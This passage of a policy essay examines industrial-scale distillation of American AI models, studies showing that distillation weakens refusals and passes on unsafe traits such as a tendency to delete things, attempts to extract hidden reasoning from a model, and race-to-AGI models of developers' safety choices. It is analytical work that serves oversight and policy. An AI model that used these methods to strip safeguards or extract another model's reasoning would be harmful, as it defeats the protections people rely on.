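Official support for the accusations is weaker than it looks. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and listed the American models that each had distilled. The list for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. GPT-5 can't have helped train the original R1, though DeepSeek may have used it for a later version or another model.

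### How much of followers' progress it explains

The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much they gained from it. Anthropic made the more moderate claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

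Lambert thinks the effect is real but shrinking. In August, he argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters most at the start of post-training, when about a million good examples can give a model the habit of reasoning in a new field. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning. The early examples matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. Open projects have struggled to improve their training recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often works better. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also considers distillation a good way to start off reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert builds models partly by distillation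 and would suffer from a crackdown on it, but his argument rests on how post-training works and seems sound to me.

The agencies said Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect. scaling01 notes that Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that Moonshot could have collected data in that time and used it in a last round of training. But 37 days is too short for Fable 5 to explain most of what Kimi K3 can do. Older Claude models, which Moonshot had used for much longer, could explain more.

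The only broad numerical estimate is still Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving in compute, and the evidence for it is thin. Some evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Compared with extra pretraining, this cut the compute needed severalfold on graduate-level science questions and over a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI suspects that such large differences between tests reflect the tests more than general ability. Other evidence comes from Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of several improvements in Olmo 3, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

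The Qwen results also show a limit of distillation. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token it generates, scored 97.3 percent on the mathematics test and 71.5 percent on the science questions. A student model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science. Narrow skills seem to fit into a small model more easily than broad knowledge does.

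On the central estimates used earlier in the lag formula, a fivefold saving would shorten the lag by 6.1 months. Followers lag less than their own compute would predict, and this saving would account for a large part of the difference. Cutting off a follower's access to any one leader's model would have a smaller effect, since the follower could switch to another leader's model or a good open-weight one.

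In April the White House said that distilled models appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks but don't really match them. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can in principle overtake the model it was distilled from, because it also learns from its own attempts. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus line, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

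Nobody has measured what share of a follower's progress comes from distillation, though *America First*, by mtslive, suggests doing so. Benchmarks can't measure this share, as SCSP admits, because a developer can get the same score by working out a method or by copying the results. My guess is that distillation shortens a follower's lag by a few months and helps most when leaders have just developed a new skill.

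### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic also argues that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. This is partly true by definition, because the filters and account monitoring around Claude are separate from the model, and a student model can't learn them from Claude's answers. It is unclear whether a student learns to refuse harmful requests as its teacher does.

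Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested this with Meditron-7B, a medical model. They sent it 48,000 ordinary medical questions and trained Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. They then gave each model 50 harmful requests, such as one for a fake prescription. The student gave unsafe answers to 86 percent, Meditron to 66 percent and the original Llama to 46 percent. Meditron was itself a poor source of safe behaviour. More importantly, the training made Llama less safe even though every example was harmless.

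Budathoki and colleagues found the same in three families of small models. In each family, they distilled a larger model into a smaller one, the student, using 15,000 harmless instructions, and measured how often the student complied with harmful requests. The percentages below are for training in the usual chat format, which marks where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. The last column shows the results when the student trained on the same instructions without a teacher.

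| Student and test | Before | After distillation | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary training did about as much damage as distillation. Most of the harm to those two models seems to come from further training on data without refusals, regardless of who wrote it. The format mattered too. Without the turn markers, compliance after distillation was only 19.2 percent for Gemma and 17.8 percent for Qwen, though Llama's still rose to 29.8 percent.

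Adding refusals to the training data does not reliably fix this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini to write refusals to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. Three open-weight students trained on these refusals became less safe on a separate set of prompts. Distillation designed around safety can work better. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model altered to refuse almost everything, and the students learned its safety behaviour without starting to refuse harmless requests.

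So distillation on ordinary tasks doesn't pass on refusals, and it often weakens those the student already has. The students in these experiments had eight billion parameters or fewer and were tested straight after distillation. A follower can add its own safety training before release, so a distilled model may still reach the public with safeguards. But the follower chooses whether to do this, and the leader's safety work doesn't make it any easier.

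Dangerous abilities may transfer more easily. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student model can get better at biology or hacking even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with both. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the effect.

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. Researchers at Anthropic and several other organisations gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, through data that looked harmless. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it works only if teacher and student start from the same base model (the model after pretraining).

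That condition makes it unlikely that Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, pass to Kimi or DeepSeek models, which have different base models. The risk is greater among the many developers who build on one popular open-weight model and train on each other's outputs. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested AI agents that learned from a teacher model prone to deleting things. After training on filtered data about other matters, students with eight billion parameters chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for untrained ones. The 35.5 percent is an average of three training runs that ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent, so the effect is hard to predict. A weaker effect also appeared between models of different sizes, which suggests the base models may not need to be identical.

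### Defences and what they cost honest users

Leaders look for accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests, trace them to a company and ban them together. Some require customers they suspect to prove their identity. These measures make distillation harder but don't end it. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Martindale considers distillation from purchased conversations especially hard to stop, since the original customer may have had an honest reason for every request.

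Developers can also make outputs less useful for training. Claude now gives summaries of its reasoning, although *The Distillation Game* found that students still learn something from summaries. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher reasons normally and a second step rewrites the reasoning so that students learn less from it. The second step is necessary because when the experimenters only told the teacher to write reasoning that would be bad for training, students scored within 3 percent of those trained on normal reasoning. The rewriting may make the reasoning less useful to customers who read it to check an answer.

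Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a further restriction, introduced in August 2026. Some followers had extracted Claude's hidden reasoning by altering the conversation around it, so the API now rejects altered conversations. The rule applied only to new accounts at first, and Anthropic extended it to all accounts when Fable 5.2 came out. Honest developers also alter conversations, for example to shorten a long one. They now have to rework their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning. The second option can use many more tokens, which customers pay for.

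Hidden countermeasures have a different drawback. The three agencies advised leaders to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, but a researcher flagged by mistake would then get worse answers and not know to complain. Requests to Fable 5 that are flagged as suspected distillation instead go to a weaker model, and the user gets a notice, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. At launch in June, however, Fable 5 also had hidden limits on work that might speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic estimated that these would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026), but researchers objected so strongly that within days it apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

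Strong defences can also push distillers to another model. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. One leader's defences therefore keep a dangerous skill from being copied only if every other model with that skill has similar defences. Restricting access has been the most reliable defence so far. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

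### What the US government has done

On July 21, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", and the next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Fable. But by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation or put any of the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to foreign organisations.

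*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) argues that the government should punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation alone. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data, and it would hurt every small developer that uses the technique lawfully. Fraud is also easier to define and prove. But this approach works less well against a company that buys transcripts from a vendor than against one that opens thousands of fake accounts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict any models.

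Lambert worries most that Congress will make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models because their developers distilled American ones. American academics and small companies rely on those models, and he thinks replacements would take more than six months to build and gain users. He also passes on the investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may help the leaders, because followers that depend on it never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. If so, cutting them off would widen the gap at first but produce stronger competitors later. Followers with plenty of compute seem more likely to become stronger, since a developer without a model to distill has to run more experiments of its own.

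## Whether a close rival makes the leader less careful: models and an experiment

If followers stay within months of the frontier, they might make AI development more dangerous in two ways. They might take more risks to catch up, and leaders might take more risks because a rival is close behind. These effects can respond differently to the size of the gap, though people often treat them as one claim. A wider gap should let the leader take fewer risks, but it may lead the follower to take more. Most of the work on both claims consists of mathematical models, and there is also one experiment. The models can show which assumptions each claim requires, but not how real companies behave.

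### The leader's safety in a simple race

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

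Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level, so it chooses

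s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Halving the lead to 0.2 cuts safety to 0.4 and raises the chance of disaster to 60 percent.

The runner-up is even less careful than the leader. Its level of precaution is s − Δ, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and this stops the leader from adding precautions. But the runner-up loses, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model, so the runner-up's recklessness does harm only by making the leader less careful.

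Both teams end up worse off than they need to be. With e = 0.5 and a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the runner-up. If the leader could bind itself to full precautions, the runner-up would win with a safety level of about 0.9. That would be worth 0.9 to the runner-up and 0.45 to the leader, so the leader would do better by losing. But without a binding promise, the leader could win the race back by giving up a little safety, and the runner-up would respond in kind, until safety fell to 0.2.

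### Which rival counts

The lead Δ is the gap between the leader and the runner-up. For a given Δ, teams further back have no effect on the leader. In late 2026, whichever developer is ahead, the runner-up is another top developer a few weeks behind, rather than a follower such as Moonshot or Amazon. On this model, followers add little to the pressure on top developers that are already racing one another. Followers would matter much more if the top developers merged or agreed to slow down together, because the best follower would then become the runner-up.

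The effect of a lag depends on how much time precautions take. A lead of Δ = 1 equals everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, so if dropping them would save M months, a lead of L months is Δ = L/M. Nobody has measured M, so the values here are only illustrative. With M = 12 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.17 when a rival is one month behind, but stays at 1 when the rival is six months behind. If M were only about a month, which is scaling01's guess for the extra safety testing that American developers do, a follower six months behind could not win by skipping that testing. But if making a very powerful system safe took three extra years, the same follower would reduce the leader's safety to 0.33, again with e = 0.5. A six-month lead may therefore be long enough for today's testing but far too short for harder safety problems.

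### Hidden capabilities and extra teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even their own. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table uses their formulas with e = 0.5 to give the chance of disaster in percent.

| Teams | μ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
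|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell how little caution it could get away with. Whether it is safer for teams to hide their capabilities from each other depends on μ. When capabilities are hidden, only weak teams skimp on safety, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from any two strong teams that are close in capability.

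Adding teams usually raises the risk. With public capabilities, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so going from two teams to five halves it. The exception is with hidden capabilities and a large μ, where the risk falls slightly, from 5 to 4 percent, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. But each added team in this model is as likely to come first as the others, so the result applies more to adding potential leaders than to adding followers. Adding a developer that is certain to be six months behind would not change the gap between the top two.

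Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied a fragmented industry directly. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* addresses the similar puzzle of why the US and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

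The critical number also matters for controls on chips and other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at that number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources may make development safer, because each firm can afford more safety work as well as more speed. Dziuda therefore favours having fewer competitors and giving more support to those that remain. The binding promise discussed above also has a more hopeful version in this model. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too.

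### How much depends on being first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, split the pressure to race into parts and put numbers on them. In this model, three equal companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. More research brings them sooner to AI that outperforms top human experts, but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the future earnings of all three. For each company, Gan calculates a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative risk that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay:

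hurdle = N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, π the share of the industry's eventual value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ how strongly an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning it. With Gan's numbers the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, made up as follows:

- 0.25 points come from discounting, meaning that money is worth more sooner.
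- 0.50 points arise because each company counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

If one rule bound all three companies, none could gain on the others, and each would take the full risk into account. The hurdle would then be only 0.25 percent. Development would take 69 months rather than 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent rather than 75 percent.

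Gan inferred the 7.5 points from assumptions rather than measuring them. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, and chose κ to make that the rational choice. The contest probably matters a lot, but nobody knows how much. Its estimated effect also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if the companies have already been made to count the full risk. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

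The companies in Gan's model are equal, so none of them is a follower, but the same formula can show the effect of a lead. With κ at 0.075, each month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one company has a six-month head start over two level rivals, the prize motive for arriving another month earlier falls by only about 4 percent for the leader and 1 percent for the rivals. A twelve-month head start cuts the leader's motive by 16 percent. On these numbers, a leader would hardly relax if the followers fell half a year further back.

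In the simple race, by contrast, a large enough lead makes the leader perfectly safe, because the team with the highest score wins for certain. In Gan's contest, a company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins only 55 percent of the time. So a follower's closeness matters most if a modest lead is enough to secure the prize. If customers keep switching to whichever model is better this month, the leader has reason to hurry whether the follower is two months behind or eight.

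A close rival can even reduce the leader's motive to race, if the leader knows it can't keep its discoveries private. Gan considers an extreme form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a shared risk, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Followers that copied everything immediately would have some of the same effect, since being first would be worth less. But real copying takes months, companies keep much of their research private, and a few months' lead can still be very profitable.

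Gan also models two attempts to make companies more careful. If one of the three cuts its research to the common-rule level, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If every company must raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the chance falls only to 54 percent, because the companies offset part of the extra safety by increasing their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Both results depend on the assumptions behind κ, so their directions are more trustworthy than their sizes.

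### When firms hold back without a rule

Companies in these models choose once and for all. Real ones can watch each other and change their minds, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for. At each moment, two firms choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, slower than racing. As long as the more capable firm's technology doesn't get ahead of safety knowledge, there is no danger. Once it does, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time. A firm's profit at a given moment is

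exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β.

The firms' choices depend on λ, the disaster rate from racing, defined as the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither firm would gain by changing only its own.

| Disaster rate | What can be an equilibrium |
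|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing, but not lasting restraint by two firms that start level |
| λ between the two cutoffs | either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety knowledge once safety has caught up. The cutoffs differ because giving up a unit of capability lowers the logarithm of a firm's profit by α if its rival keeps racing, but only by α − β if the rival gives up a unit too. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research advancing at a rate of g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so much smaller dangers are enough to make firms hold back. Greater patience also favours pacing.

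In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up, but the leader may wait for it if the leader's own technology isn't too far ahead of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts with a small lead and slows to the speed of safety research until the follower draws level, and then both pace themselves. Waiting is worthwhile only if the leader expects restraint afterwards. If it expects the follower to keep racing, waiting earns it 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing straight away, so it races. A close follower therefore doesn't have to make the leader reckless, if the leader trusts the follower to show restraint once they are level.

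The follower's racing is harmless here because only the most capable technology creates danger. That assumption is reasonable for an accident that only a very advanced system could cause, but it fits poorly with misuse of a follower's weaker model, which may have few safeguards.

Hidden capabilities also have a different effect in this model than in the one-off race. Teams in a one-off race can use information to judge how much caution they can drop, but firms in a continuing race can also use it to respond to cheating. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L(1 − g) if its progress stays hidden for a time L, so a longer delay makes cheating more tempting. For intermediate risks, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Real developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the continuing race seems closer to their situation. But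 Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, so the delay isn't negligible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten it.

A rival can also make a firm wait longer. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release a product now or test it first. A release shows whether the product is safe, and because the two products are similar, the other firm also learns something about its own. If testing is good and being first brings a large advantage, both firms may release too early. If testing is poor, each may wait, hoping to learn from the other's release. Followers are well placed to do this because they can see what happens to a leader's model before releasing their own. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product to prevent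 further harm, which is impossible with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### A careful frontrunner and a reckless laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the two claims separately. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses is perfectly safe but slower. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. C is the harm that catastrophe does to each state, on a scale where winning safely has a benefit of 1.

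A state pauses if C is high enough. The table shows the threshold, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix, for a race where the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is fairly likely to win (σ = 0.1, where σ measures technological uncertainty). The lead is measured on a scale where racing instead of pausing is worth 0.15.

| Situation | Frontrunner pauses if C is at least | Laggard pauses if C is at least |
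|---|---|---|
| No lead, other state pauses | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| No lead, other state races | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Lead of 0.2, other state pauses | 0 | 3.6 |
| Lead of 0.2, other state races | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A wider gap makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. When C = 2 and neither state leads, both pausing is stable, because neither gains by racing alone, but both racing is also stable. The chance of catastrophe is 0 if they trust each other enough to pause and 15 percent if they don't. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races whatever the other does. The laggard then wins about 38 percent of the time, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 6 percent. Widening the gap therefore lowers the risk if two equal states would have raced, but raises it if they would have agreed to pause.

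The model was meant to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, and under some conditions the moratorium does. The laggard is harder to persuade, so C has to exceed the laggard's threshold. If losing the race safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the threshold for equal states that expect each other to pause drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling σ, which makes a small lead less predictive of who will win, has about the same effect.

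Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any government puts the harm above its threshold. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The model has only two states, which each choose once, and it leaves out the problem of checking whether a state has paused.

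### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play such a race online, each running a company. In every round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and always earned more points in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, which far outweighed the one or two points typically earned per round.

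Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the winner. The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the greater their chance of losing everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. Players saw each other's choices and positions. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and their 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then explored which factors did predict them. The figures below convert the estimates from their fullest model into changes in the chance of choosing Unsafe, for a player who would otherwise choose it half the time.

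| Circumstance | Chance of choosing Unsafe | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the previous round | 65 percent | 0.002 |
| One step further behind, after both had chosen Safe | 57 percent | 0.048 |

Fernández Domingos and Han say that these results were exploratory and don't show what caused what. Researchers who look for patterns after their predictions fail will sometimes find one by chance, so a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence. When Fernández Domingos and Han left each player's first-round choice out of the model, the p-value for falling behind rose to 0.113.

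A more serious problem with the title's claim is that the effect of falling behind applies only after both players chose Safe. That was a minority of rounds, since people chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall. After both had chosen Unsafe, the same model's estimates imply that a player one step further behind would choose Unsafe less often, 45 percent of the time instead of 50. In a simpler version that averages over what the players had just done, those who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment gives little support to a general rule that people who fall behind take more risks.

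The experiment also can't show whether followers take more risks or leaders take fewer, because the analysis fits a single straight line to the gap between the players and either behavior would produce the same result. The rules probably matter too. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe, earn more each round and risk nothing. A real follower would be harmed by any large disaster, whoever caused it.

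The stronger finding is that people tended to match an opponent's Unsafe choice. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two players who both like taking risks will seem to copy each other. When the researchers gave each pair its own baseline, the corresponding increase was only from 50 to 57 percent (p = 0.057). But if matching is real and carries over to companies, a follower that openly cuts corners could weaken a leader's caution more than one that is merely close behind.

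## How rivals enter leaders' safety policies and release decisions

If a close rival makes leaders less careful, this should show in their decisions about when to train and release models, and in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competitors in their frameworks. Yet in the second half of 2026 both companies slowed down even though a rival could have gained from it.

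### What the clauses allow

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* introduced an exception that lets OpenAI "adjust" these requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

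Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. The first group includes protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors.

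| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
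| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model meets the policy's demanding standard for "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which comes close to meeting the second condition, though the policy uses a different baseline. Since April, Anthropic has also said it may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

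### Whether followers can trigger the clauses

OpenAI's announcement does not define "frontier AI developer", so OpenAI would decide how broadly to read it. A narrow reading covers only leaders. The purpose of the clause supports a broader reading, because a follower that reaches High capability six months after OpenAI can still release a high-risk system that could do the same harm.

How far behind followers are can affect what Anthropic's first commitment requires, because the commitment depends on the terms "soon" and "significant lead", which the company also leaves undefined. If any lead over three months counted as significant, and Anthropic's nearest competitor was a follower six months behind, Anthropic might have to delay for up to three months, until its lead was no longer significant. Each extra month of lag would add a month to the longest possible delay. But other leaders are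 only weeks behind, so followers would determine the length of the delay only if those leaders fell back or stopped.

The second commitment is easier for a follower to void, because it applies only if all competitors at or near the highly capable level have strong safety measures. One careless follower about to reach that level would be enough. A follower that released the weights of a highly capable model would probably count as careless, since users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The third commitment refers to any competitor, so a follower with a cheap and effective safety measure could push Anthropic to improve.

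Followers also affect how well a leader should guard its weights. Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats, but a capable follower that stayed outside, or a state that backed it, could raise the level of security they all need.

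### The least careful developer

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

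Critics reply that such clauses let the least careful developer set the standard. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. The loss of trust could do practical as well as moral harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same, and a promise that lapses under competition gives rivals less reason to expect that.

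The argument for relaxing a safeguard is strongest when the danger is misuse of an ability that anyone can already get. If a follower's downloadable model will help with a certain attack, a leader's refusal to help with it protects few people. But a leader's newest model can do things that the follower's can't, so the follower's release gives no reason to relax safeguards on those abilities.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If one company's model escapes human control, a second company's model escaping adds to the danger. Anthropic's other point, that a developer that stops loses its influence, still applies, but it is hard to test, and any developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same claim.

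Another weakness of OpenAI's condition about overall risk is that many small increases can add up. If ten developers each relaxed a safeguard and added one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, each could call its own contribution small, but together they would add about ten points.

Anthropic deals with part of this problem. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with other companies' models to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. These rules make the company's reasoning easier to challenge, but they set no limit on the total risk.

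### Signs of hurry

In the clearest recent case of a rival speeding up a leader, the rival was Google, itself a leader. After Google successfully launched Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. This shows competitive urgency, but it is not evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests.

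Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, gives more direct evidence of shorter testing. Some outside evaluators told Axios that they had far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios links this to American frontier companies racing to market, which suggests pressure from other leaders more than from followers, but it names no particular rival. Competition is only part of the problem. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, and large tests need expensive computing. Because companies grant access voluntarily, evaluators have to stay on good terms with them, which makes it harder to insist on more time.

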